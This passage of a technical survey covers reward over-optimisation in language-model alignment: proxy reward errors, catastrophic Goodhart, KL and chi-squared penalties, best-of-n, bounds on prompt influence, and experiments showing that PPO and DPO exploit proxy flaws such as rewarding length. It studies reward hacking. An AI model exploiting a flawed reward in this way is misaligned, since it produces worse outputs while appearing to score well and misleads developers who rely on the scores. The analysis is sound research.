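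They conclude that harm grows as the errors grow and as the penalty weakens. This is true of the bound, but it may not be true of the actual shortfall. Suppose two equally likely responses have gold rewards of 0 and 1 and proxy rewards of 0 and 0.5. At λ = 1, training on the gold reward produces the better response 73% of the time, and training on the proxy produces it 62% of the time. When the penalty weakens to λ = 0.1, both figures are above 99%. The proxy understates the difference but ranks the responses correctly, so stronger optimisation nearly eliminates the shortfall. An error does lasting damage when it changes which responses rank highest. A shortfall is also a milder failure than over-optimisation, since the gold reward may still be rising.

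The bound also gives a reason to average several reward models. If the errors of n models are independent and average to zero, the RMS error of their mean falls in proportion to 1/√n, and the bound falls with it. Averaging four models halves the error, and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter.

Real reward models often share errors, which averaging doesn't remove. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with an RMS of 0.3 and an independent part with an RMS of 0.4. The RMS error is then 0.5 for one model and 0.32 for the average of sixteen, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.3. If every model overrates long answers, so will the average. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover this kind of systematic bias.

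They also describe an error that the usual training method can't detect. Suppose annotators compare answers that show their reasoning only with one another, and short direct answers only with one another. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer with reasoning would fit the data equally well. The comparisons barely determine the relative value of the two kinds of answer, yet a policy trained on the scores may end up producing only one kind.

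### When a tiny change earns a huge reward

The KL penalty discourages large changes in probability, but it gives little protection if a tiny change is enough to produce an enormous proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this is possible whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, which means that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. For such a proxy, a policy can have an average reward as high as you like while its KL divergence from the reference model is as close to zero as you like.

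The proof picks a high score t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for some fixed c. This adds at least about c to the average score, however large t is. The cost in nats is roughly

(c/t) · log[ (c/t) / P(score > t) ]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t increases.

Suppose one response in t² has a reward above t. Raising the share of responses with rewards above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred increases the average reward by about 20 and requires a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Raising the share above 1,000,000 from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 increases the average by about the same amount and requires 0.00015 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, increasing the average by 20 would require 200 nats.

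Users would hardly notice either change, because at least 99% of responses would be the same as before. If the gold reward is not itself heavy-tailed, it stays close to its starting value while the proxy reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart" because all the benefit of alignment disappears, although the model need not become worse than the reference. For a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every λ, so the objective has no maximum, no matter how strong a penalty of this form is.

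Selection can fail in the same way when a system keeps sampling until a response reaches a set score. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and the gold reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the required score eventually brings the average gold reward back to that of the reference model. At that point, almost every response that passes does so because of a huge error, so its quality is no better than usual.

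Light-tailed errors are much safer. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the gold reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit. They point out that the errors probably aren't independent of the gold reward in practice.

They then looked at the tails of the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were roughly normal, as were the larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The larger model's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. A search for adversarial text also found nothing worth exploiting. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with a typical 0.33, but Llama was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats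 of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

This suggests that these reward models were safe from this failure, although light-tailed scores don't strictly prove light-tailed errors. A model with a maximum response length also has a finite number of possible responses, so its rewards have an upper limit. The theorem is therefore relevant when scores behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the range that optimisation can reach. Developers can remove the risk by capping the reward.

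### Errors on responses that the data rarely contain

A reward model can also go wrong because it was trained on too few examples. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, describe a case with one good response, which has a true reward of 1, and two bad ones, which each have a true reward of 0. People compare the good response with one of the bad ones 1,000 times, and with the other only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the bad response wins that single comparison 27% of the time. If it does, the reward that best fits the data is infinitely higher for that bad response than for the good one. No finite penalty on distance then stops the policy from always giving the bad response. Zhu and colleagues address this by gradually replacing the recorded choices with the reward model's predicted probabilities, which reduces the influence of rare comparisons.

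Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is the wrong way to account for this uncertainty. They use the coverage coefficient, which is the average of aligned(y)/reference(y) over the aligned model's responses. If the preference data come from the reference model, a high coefficient means that the aligned model often gives responses that the data rarely contain. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the coefficient, C, to the reward model's errors:

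|average error under the aligned model| ≤ √C · RMS error under the reference model

Suppose the reward model has an RMS error of 0.1 on the reference model's responses. The average error is then at most 0.2 for a policy with C = 4, but it could be as high as 10 for a policy with C = 10,000.

KL divergence barely reflects the difference, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Giving a tenth of the probability to a one-in-a-million response, as in the earlier example, gives a KL divergence of only 1.06 nats but raises C to about 10,000. A low C guarantees a low KL divergence, since D(aligned‖reference) is at most log C, but a low KL divergence does not guarantee a low C.

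Huang and colleagues therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence, which is C − 1 up to a constant factor. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z = aligned(y)/reference(y). Suppose λ = 0.1 and the proxy overrates by one point a response whose probability would otherwise stay the same. If the normalising constant stays fixed, the response's probability grows by a factor of 22,000 under the KL penalty, but only by a factor of about 9 under the combined KL and chi-squared penalty.

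This gives χPO a stronger guarantee. The amount of data it needs to do nearly as well as a target policy depends on that policy's own coverage coefficient. Without this caution, the amount can depend on the worst coefficient among all the policies the model could represent, including ones nobody would want. The guarantee also means that, with enough data, the trained policy is never much worse than the reference model.

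Best-of-n has a built-in limit of this kind because it cannot make any response more than n times as likely as before. If every individual response has negligible probability, best-of-n has a coverage coefficient of n²/(2n − 1), or 8.3 for n = 16. With normally distributed rewards, the policy with the highest reward at the same KL divergence has a coefficient of 39, so best-of-16 has less scope to magnify errors on rare responses. This advantage depends on keeping n small, because the best-of-n coefficient grows roughly as n/2.

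The guarantee for χPO assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the preference data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) object that this is often false in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Developers commonly train small models on comparisons between responses from larger proprietary models, whose probabilities they cannot see. A response can then be common in the data but rare under the reference model, or the reverse.

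Their alternative, PEPO, splits the data into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It then adjusts the policies' probabilities to a common scale and gives each response a probability based on the lowest of them. If a fluke in one subset leads its policy to favour a response, a low probability from another policy can keep the final probability low, whereas averaging reward models would only reduce the fluke's effect. Barla and colleagues prove their guarantee for finite lists of prompts and responses, and report better results than DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

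The theoretical condition for selecting responses from an unchanged model need not involve distance. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, assume that every response is either good or bad, and that the reference model gives a good one with at least some minimum probability. If that probability is 10%, 46 samples are enough to include a good response 99% of the time. Recognising it is harder. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a system can learn to do this from labelled examples exactly when the set of possible reward functions is not too complex, in a sense that they define.

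### A nearer policy that does more harm

Of two policies with similar proxy rewards, the one closer to the reference model is not necessarily safer, as a small example shows. Suppose a model can give three responses to a question. A is a plain correct answer, B is a polished but wrong answer, and C is an excellent answer that the model almost never writes. The proxy reward gives B and C the same score.

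| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gold reward | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Now consider a policy that moves probability from A to B, and another that moves it from A to C:

| | Reference | More B | More C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.899, 0.1, 0.001 | 0.499, 0.5, 0.001 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |
| D(aligned‖reference), nats | 0 | 0.51 | 2.78 |
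| Average proxy reward | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Average gold reward | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |

The harmful policy, which writes more B, is much closer to the reference model than the good policy, which writes more C. Other measures also put the harmful policy closer. D(reference‖aligned) is 0.37 nats for the policy with more B and 0.72 for the one with more C, and their coverage coefficients are 2.8 and 250. A chi-squared penalty would discourage the good change, towards C, even more strongly than a KL penalty does. The chi-squared penalty guards against errors from a lack of data, but the reference model writes B a tenth of the time, so data on B shouldn't be scarce. The proxy may overrate B because the annotators did, and more of their comparisons wouldn't correct that.

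Optimising this proxy mainly adds probability to B. B and C have the same proxy reward, so the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and B remains 100 times as common as C. The gold reward falls at every value of λ. Best-of-n does the same if it breaks ties at random. With n = 7, it picks B about 52% of the time, and the average gold reward falls to 0.49. To reach the policy with more C, a developer would need something that distinguishes C from B, such as a better reward model or an instruction describing what makes C good.

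Less distance therefore does not imply less harm, so if context-based alignment moves a model less than fine-tuning does, that alone won't show that it is safer.

### Comparing weights, selection and prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a framework that covers weight training, selection and prompt optimisation. The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments on language models. Wahi represents each method by the set of policies it could produce with a given budget, and asks how far the proxy reward could exceed the gold reward within that set.

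Distance does limit this gap. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, then

|change in average error| ≤ M · √(D(aligned‖reference)/2)

This standard inequality holds however a system produces the change in its responses. In the example above, M is 2. For the policy with more B, the bound is 1.01 and the average error rises by 0.80. For the policy with more C, the bound is 2.36 but the average error doesn't change, so a larger distance allows more error without requiring it.

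The same inequality applies directly to the gold reward, with M as the range of gold rewards. At 0.02 nats, the average gold reward can fall by at most a tenth of its range, but by 2 nats the bound equals the whole range and guarantees nothing. Since 2 nats is a modest distance for whole responses, a limit on KL divergence gives a firm guarantee only when the model has barely changed.

Wahi also proves that if one method can produce every policy that another can, its worst possible gap is at least as large. If weight training could reproduce the effect of any prompt, its worst case would therefore be at least as bad as prompting's. Researchers would have to show that it can do so for the models and methods they compare. Even then, the result would apply only to the worst policy available to each method, and a prompt search might find an exploit that a training run misses.

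Wahi uses a numerical example with five possible outputs to show how much the results can depend on where the proxy's errors are. It represents weight training by the reweighted optimum, selection by best-of-n, and prompting by a restricted family of distributions that can shift only a limited distance in either direction. The average gold reward starts at 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, reweighting raises the gold reward to 0.67 before it falls to 0.40, and best-of-n raises it to 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10. The restricted family can't shift far enough to reach the worst outputs, and its gold reward ends at 0.60.

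When the proxy instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, all three methods lower the gold reward. The prompt stand-in ends at 0.04, because it can exploit an error this close to the starting point without moving far. Wahi chose the stand-in's limits for the illustration and doesn't claim that real prompts have the same limits.

Wahi also warns against using a prompt's length or number of edits in place of its measured distance, because a single line can change a model's behaviour greatly and a long addition may hardly change it.

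## Theory: how far a context can move an unchanged model

Context-based alignment leaves the model's weights unchanged. If a developer removes the context, the model is therefore guaranteed to give every response the same probability as before, so its distance from the reference model is zero on every query. This holds however badly the model behaved while the context was in place.

Fine-tuning is reversible too, if the developer has kept the original weights. But until someone restores them, the change affects every input, including those nobody considered during training, whereas a prompt affects only the queries it accompanies.

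The guarantee covers the model but not the text it has already written. A chatbot reads its earlier answers as part of the conversation, and some systems store notes for later use, so a deleted prompt can still have effects. Wahi points out that a misleading explanation in one conversation may spoil one answer, while a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a class of later answers. Developers can at least read such a prompt and restore an earlier version.

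Some theorists treat a context as a temporary change of weights. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) builds on a proof that an attention layer processing a context gives the same output as an implicit model after one step of gradient descent. The implicit model exists only while the actual model is processing the text. But if a context can have the same effect as a gradient step, keeping the weights fixed doesn't guarantee that the step is small.

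### A bound for one attention layer

Kaneko and Baldwin prove a limit on how far a context made up of earlier outputs and their scores can move a model. Their proof uses a simplified model with a single attention layer, the component that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of the text. The layer gives each earlier item a weight and adds a weighted sum of information about the items to the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model calculates the probabilities of its possible outputs.

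Kaneko and Baldwin set this layer's parameters by hand so that each example's attention weight equals its score. If the vector yᵢ represents output i and rᵢ is its score, the hidden state moves from h to

h + (η/N) · (r₁y₁ + r₂y₂ + … + r_N·y_N)

where N is the number of examples and η is a step size built into the layer. Outputs with high scores pull the hidden state towards themselves more strongly than outputs with low scores.

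The shift is η times an average of N vectors, each no longer than r_max · y_max, where r_max is the largest absolute score and y_max is the length of the longest output vector. The shift can therefore be no longer than η · r_max · y_max, and adding more examples doesn't raise this limit.

The effect of a shift on the probabilities depends on where the hidden state starts. When two outputs are evenly balanced, a small shift changes their probabilities a lot, and when one is nearly certain, it changes them very little. Let Λ be the greatest sensitivity in any direction, at any point on the path from the old hidden state to the new one. (Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix along that path.) Kaneko and Baldwin write the KL divergence as an exact integral over the path, then replace the sensitivity at each point with Λ:

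D(prompted‖reference) ≤ ½ · Λ · (η · r_max · y_max)²

Suppose a model has two possible outputs, A and B, with output vectors of +1 and −1. The hidden state is 0, which makes them equally likely. The context lists A with a score of 1 and B with a score of 0, and η is 1. The hidden state moves to 0.5 and the probability of A rises to 73%, a distance of 0.111 nats. Λ is 1 here, so the theorem gives a limit of 0.5 nats. If the scores had been wrongly reversed, the model would have moved just as far toward B, and the bound would still hold because it limits only the size of the move.

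If the same scores are written as percentages, 100 and 0, the hidden state moves to 50 and the model answers A practically every time. The true distance is 0.69 nats, but the theorem's limit is 5,000. Real models don't seem this sensitive to units, since those that Kaneko and Baldwin tested improved about as much with percentages as with decimals. One reason may be that real attention layers rescale their weights to add up to one. Kaneko and Baldwin give a version of their construction with this rescaling, in which the shift cannot exceed y_max, whatever the scores.

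Kaneko and Baldwin acknowledge that the theorem covers only one layer of linear attention, whereas a real model has dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them. They don't claim that trained models use their hand-built parameters, although they did find attention heads that track scores in a similar way.

The theorem also covers only one update. People who use scored contexts often run many rounds, feeding new outputs and scores back in, and Kaneko and Baldwin say their result doesn't limit the cumulative shift. If each round's shift added to the last, ten rounds could move the hidden state ten times as far as one. Because the bound depends on the square of the shift, the bound would then be a hundred times as large for the same Λ.

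The theorem also does not rule out mode collapse, where the model gives only a few answers after repeated rounds. A single round might be enough to cause it, since in the two-output example any limit above 0.69 nats allows a complete loss of variety.

### From one layer to a whole model

The second half of the argument, which goes from the hidden state to the probabilities, does carry over to real models. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, study systems that leave the weights alone and add a vector u to the last hidden state before each token. A matrix W then turns the hidden state into logits, the raw scores that determine the tokens' probabilities. They prove that at each token

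D(steered‖reference) ≤ ½ · σ_max(W)² · ‖u‖²

where σ_max(W) is the most that W can stretch any vector and ‖u‖ is the length of u. This holds for the output layer of an ordinary language model, without Kaneko and Baldwin's simplifications.

To apply the bound to a prompt, we would need to know how far the prompt can move the last hidden state. Many models rescale that state to a roughly fixed length, which limits the movement, but the resulting bound is too loose to be useful. With 4,096 dimensions the length might be 64, so two hidden states could be up to 128 apart. Even if σ_max(W) were only 1, the bound would be about 8,200 nats per token.

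Entesari and colleagues also measured how far steering moved LFM2.5-1.2B, a small instruction-tuned model, from its unsteered version. They searched for vectors that raised a reward model's scores on 100 prompts, with responses of up to 512 tokens. An existing steering method, AISP, moved the model 304 nats. Their own method moved it 162 nats without a penalty on distance and 47 nats with one. They added up the per-token divergences along the unsteered model's responses, so these figures aren't exact distances between whole responses, but they do show how large the changes at individual tokens can be when a model's weights stay the same.

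The length of the vectors predicted their effect poorly. Without the penalty they were 40% longer, which by itself would roughly double the distance, but the distance more than tripled. Direction also matters, because some changes to the hidden state hardly affect the probabilities, and a vector that adds the same amount to every logit doesn't change them at all.

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a prompt of k tokens can't produce certain outputs from a single attention layer. The layer's output depends partly on the text that follows the prompt. If this part points too far away from the desired output, the prompt can't cancel it. The amount a prompt can cancel grows in proportion to k, so the theorem rules out fewer outputs for longer prompts. Like Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem, it covers only one layer and doesn't directly show what a whole model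 will write.

### Conditioning on a text

A more general bound doesn't depend on a model's architecture at all. Suppose P is a single, coherent probability distribution over pairs of a context and a response. The overall probability of a response y is then an average over every possible context, weighted by how probable each context is. A particular context C contributes P(C) · P(y|C) to that average, so

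P(y) ≥ P(C) · P(y|C)

The context can therefore make no response more than 1/P(C) times as likely as before. Taking logarithms and averaging over responses gives

D(P(·|C)‖P) ≤ −log P(C)

This closely resembles the rule for a system that samples until a response passes. One could sample from P(·|C) by drawing context–response pairs and discarding them until the context is C. A fraction P(C) of the pairs would pass, so the distribution of accepted pairs is log(1/P(C)) nats from the original, and the distribution of responses alone can't have moved further than that.

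The bound is informative when the context is fairly probable. A context that would have occurred one time in twenty can move the responses by at most 3 nats. Prompts are usually far less probable. If the tokens of a 100-token prompt have an average surprise of 3 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 5% each, the limit is 300 nats. That is enough to make a model certain to write a passage that it would otherwise have written once in 10¹³⁰ attempts. The limit has to be about this high because a prompt can dictate a passage word for word, but this makes it too high to rule out a large shift from an ordinary prompt of the same length.

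A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, need not satisfy even this bound. Bhargava and colleagues treat a language model as a function that takes any list of tokens and returns a distribution over the next one. When the model generates text from a blank start, this function defines a coherent distribution over whole texts, and the bound holds if the reference is the average over all the contexts that the model might have written first. In practice, though, the reference is the model's response to a query with no context in front of it. The model calculates this response separately, and nothing in its design makes the result equal to the average.

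Suppose a model gives a context C a probability of 0.5 and answers in French 99% of the time after it. Averaged over contexts, the model must then answer in French at least 49.5% of the time. With no context, the same model could still answer in French only 0.1% of the time. The bound would be 0.69 nats, but the actual distance would be at least 6.8 nats. Training on ordinary text probably makes a model's no-context rate roughly match its average over contexts, but this would have to be tested.

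Prompts are also limited by how much information they carry. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, give the example of a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. Severity varies continuously, so patients who need slightly different treatment report the same number, and no model that sees only the number can treat all of them ideally. This limits how many tasks can be distinguished by prompt, but not how much any one prompt can change the model's output. A prompt that can only be "English" or "French" carries at most one bit, yet it could change every word of the response.

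### How far a short instruction can go

Consider an instruction to answer in French. Suppose that the first token of a response is French one time in a thousand without the instruction and 99% of the time with it, and that the relative probabilities within each language stay the same. The KL divergence at that token is

0.99 · log(0.99/0.001) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.999) = 6.8 nats

By the best-of-n formula, best-of-1,000 can move a model by at most 5.9 nats over a whole response. The instruction moves the model further than that at a single token. In the film-review experiment by Amini and colleagues, DPO moved GPT-2 about as far as the best-of-1,000 limit over a whole continuation.

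Later tokens may add little to the difference between the prompted and unprompted models. Once a response has begun in French, for example, the unprompted model would usually continue in French too, so the two models' next-token distributions are similar from then on.

Selection could produce the same change, but matching the instruction's 99% would take about 4,600 samples. With 1,000 samples, a scorer that favours French would have a French response to select only 63% of the time. The instruction needs only a few words and one sample because the model has already learned what such instructions mean.

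For a user who reads French, all 6.8 nats may be an improvement, but an instruction to agree with the user or to sound certain could be just as short.

Bhargava and colleagues searched for short prefixes that would make a chosen token the most likely next token after a Wikipedia passage. They tested the pretrained models Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, and allowed meaningless strings as prefixes. Prefixes of ten tokens or fewer succeeded at least 85% of the time when the chosen token was already among the model's 75 most likely.

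They then picked targets evenly from Falcon-7B's whole vocabulary, so most were tokens the model would almost never write. The search succeeded for 46% of them, though it may have missed prefixes that would have worked for the rest. Among the successes, prefix length hardly depended on how unlikely the token had been, and some of the least likely tokens needed four prompt tokens or fewer. The results concern ranks, not probabilities, so they can't be converted into nats, and they cover one token at a time. But they are strong evidence against using a prompt's length to measure its effect.

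### Limits on text and limits on behaviour

Wahi notes that capping prompt length leaves a developer with a finite number of prompts, but that the cap sets no useful numerical limit on how far any of them moves the model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of exactly ten tokens.

A length cap does help with a different problem. When a developer picks the prompt with the best average score on a set of test queries, some of that score is luck. A cap leaves fewer possible prompts, and so fewer chances to find one that happens to suit the test queries. For scores between 0 and 1 on 1,000 independent queries, a standard statistical bound limits luck's contribution to the winning average, with 95% confidence, to at most 0.24 for ten-token prompts and 0.74 for 100-token prompts. A cap doesn't protect against a scorer that makes the same mistake on every set of queries.

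Limits on editing are weaker still. Wahi observes that one edit can replace a large block of text, and a limit on each round of optimisation doesn't limit the total. A search that may change ten words per round can completely rewrite a 500-word prompt in 50 rounds. A small edit can also reverse an instruction, such as deleting the word "not". Such limits are worth having because they make changes easier for people to review, but any effect on drift is incidental.

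To limit drift, a developer has to restrict the model's behaviour, for example by measuring the KL divergence between its outputs with and without each candidate prompt and rejecting prompts that exceed a budget. The previous section's limit on how far the gold reward can fall then applies. Wahi recommends measuring drift on queries that the search hasn't used, but the result is still an estimate for those queries, and a prompt that passes may greatly change the model's behaviour on other kinds. With best-of-n, capping n limits the KL divergence on every query without any measurement.

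A prompted system could have a comparable guarantee if it limited the change at every token. *HDPO* (2026) proves a standard lemma: if no logit changes by more than δ, the KL divergence at that token is at most δ²/2. A developer could run the model with and without the prompt and clip the change in each logit to 0.2. This would keep the KL divergence to at most 0.02 nats per token, or 10 nats over a 500-token response, on every query. However, each token would require two runs of the model, and the prompt would be much less effective. The instruction to answer in French could raise the probability of a French first token from 0.001 to only about 0.0015.

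## Controlled experiments: training and best-of-n against a proxy reward

Bounds of this kind describe the worst an imperfect proxy could do at a given distance. To find out what usually happens, researchers have to optimise against a real proxy and check the results with a gold reward. Human judgements are too expensive to serve as that reward, because the differences are small and each curve needs precise averages at many levels of optimisation. Gao and colleagues used a reward model as the judge instead, and several later experiments copy their design.

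### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues used a gold model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on their contractors' rankings. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with it and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO. The reference model was GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning. They scaled the gold reward so that the reference model averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation.

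As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and fell. Writing d for the square root of D(aligned‖reference), the researchers fitted these curves to the gold reward:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the first term, αd, is the square-root law again. The second term, βd², is the reward lost to the proxy's errors, and it grows faster than the first.

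The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, where the gain is 1.25 standard deviations. By the usual formula for best-of-n, reaching this distance takes about 1,400 samples. The gain would fall back to zero at 25 nats, but that would take about 200 billion samples, so a real system would stop long before losing the whole gain.

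Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a close fit to data they had already seen. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported, because its slope is infinite at d = 0 and so it can't be right for very small changes. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

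Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. In the invented example, halving β doubles the best possible gain to 2.5 but moves the peak to 25 nats, which is out of reach for best-of-n. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, since proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times didn't help.

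Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses and gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so the pattern may not extend to much larger models.

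The fall in gold reward also says something about the proxy's errors. Suppose that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. A response whose proxy reward is one point above average then has an expected gold reward that is above average by

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, each point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward. The proxy overstates the improvement, but selecting for it never makes responses worse, so simple noise can't explain a peak in gold reward. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better because this was true of every answer in its training data. It will then keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

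### Training spends more distance than selection

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement. It also had to move further before the gold reward began to fall. To see what this does to a comparison, take α = 0.7 and β = 0.25 for reinforcement learning, which are again invented, and keep the earlier values for best-of-n:

| Distance, nats | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
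|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| 36.6 | −1.27 | 1.51 |

Best-of-n looks better than reinforcement learning at 4 nats, but at 16 nats it appears badly over-optimised and reinforcement learning looks far better. No one would run best-of-n at 16 nats, though, because it would take 24 million samples per query. Each method has its own useful range, so a comparison at one fixed distance mostly reflects where that distance falls in the two ranges.

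Best-of-n always samples from the original model, so its distance from that model grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy the previous update produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. If 100 updates moved a policy 4 nats, 200 would move it about 16.

The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than distance from the reference model. At first, reinforcement learning needed a somewhat higher proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward. Best-of-n stayed much closer to the reference model, but this brought only a small advantage early on and none at the peak. This matters for any claim that a method is safer because it drifts less.

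Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since measured how much reward each method gains for a given KL distance from the reference model. They estimated the reward–KL frontier from 10,000 responses per query, then plotted best-of-n, PPO and GRPO against it on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with Pythia-1B and responding safely to harmful requests with Zephyr-7B. Both reference models had already had supervised fine-tuning. Best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, was on or close to the frontier at every distance. PPO and GRPO were well below it, even though the researchers searched extensively for good training settings and reported the best run of each.

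They suggest that current reinforcement learning has a structural weakness, but there may be a simpler explanation. Best-of-n runs a new search for every query, which takes a lot of compute. PPO and GRPO have to store a general improvement in one set of weights and then answer with a single sample, so we would expect them to lose some reward. The reward in these plots is the one each method was optimising, so if that reward is wrong, a method on the frontier exploits the error as efficiently as possible.

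### What the KL penalty bought

Most of the reinforcement learning runs in Gao and colleagues' study had no KL penalty. A separate set of runs varied the penalty's strength, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty gave a higher proxy reward at a given KL distance but didn't measurably improve the gold reward. All the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against distance, and the penalty only determined how far along it they went.

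The penalty therefore worked like stopping the training early. It can still help, because a run that settles at 10 nats does less damage than one that continues to 50. But a developer who can't see the gold reward can't tell which penalty puts the policy at the peak, just as they couldn't tell when to stop training.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO limits the size of each update, which also slows the drift. They observed that this limit led to less over-optimisation than the explicit KL penalty did, and they don't know why. Some implementations of the penalty can also push training in the wrong direction, so a different implementation might give a different result. The finding shows that a KL penalty can fail to improve the trade-off between gold reward and distance, but not that it always will.

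### DPO over-optimises too

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether DPO and two close relatives, IPO and SLiC, over-optimise even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. All three calculate the same margin z for each preference pair, which is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, but they use different losses. DPO minimises −log σ(z), which keeps falling as the margin grows. SLiC minimises max(0, 1 − z), which is zero once the margin reaches 1. IPO minimises (z − 1)², which rises again if the margin exceeds 1.

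The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The reference models were the same models after supervised fine-tuning on summaries. Seven values of λ gave each method seven effective budgets of KL divergence. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset, and the model's win rate served as the gold reward.

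For all three methods, the win rate rose with distance and then fell. With the loosest budgets, it peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data, roughly 23,000 pairs. After that, the models kept moving away from the reference while their summaries got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest and started to deteriorate almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model deteriorated less, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation. SLiC behaved much like DPO, which hints that pushing large margins back down may help more than just not enlarging them further. DPO and SLiC showed similar trends with Gemma2-2b on a dataset of helpful and harmless responses.

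Rafailov and colleagues report that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fits about equally well. The data show a peak but aren't enough to determine which of the two formulas describes DPO.

Length was an obvious possible cause of the over-optimisation, since DPO tends to make responses longer and judges often like longer responses. Rafailov and colleagues retrained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a correction that discourages it from using length to separate preferred and rejected summaries. This changed the relation between win rate and distance, but the win rate still peaked and fell, and the correction may even have made the fall worse. At small distances the corrected model also did worse than the standard one. DPO evidently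 exploits other features as well as length.

Developers can't tell from the implicit reward when this is happening. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at identifying the preferred summary predicted how good a model's own summaries were. To find the peak, developers have to generate responses and have someone or something else judge them.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that this happens because preference pairs leave too much undetermined. Suppose a model can give three responses, A, B and C, and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. If the reference model makes A and B equally likely, DPO's loss is lowest when the trained policy does too. The loss is the same whether the policy gives A and B 50% each or gives them 1% each and the remaining 98% to C, which nobody has judged. Because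 DPO never samples from the policy during training, nothing in the process would show that the policy now answers C almost every time.

They also trained a small network on a single preference pair, in an artificial task with 27 possible sequences of choices. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and the probability of the preferred sequence often fell. A single pair is an extreme case, but real preference datasets also cover only a tiny share of the possible responses.

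These experiments fit the strict definition of over-optimisation less well than Gao's, because they have no separate proxy reward to track. Even so, more optimisation on preference data eventually lowered output quality, as judged by GPT-4.

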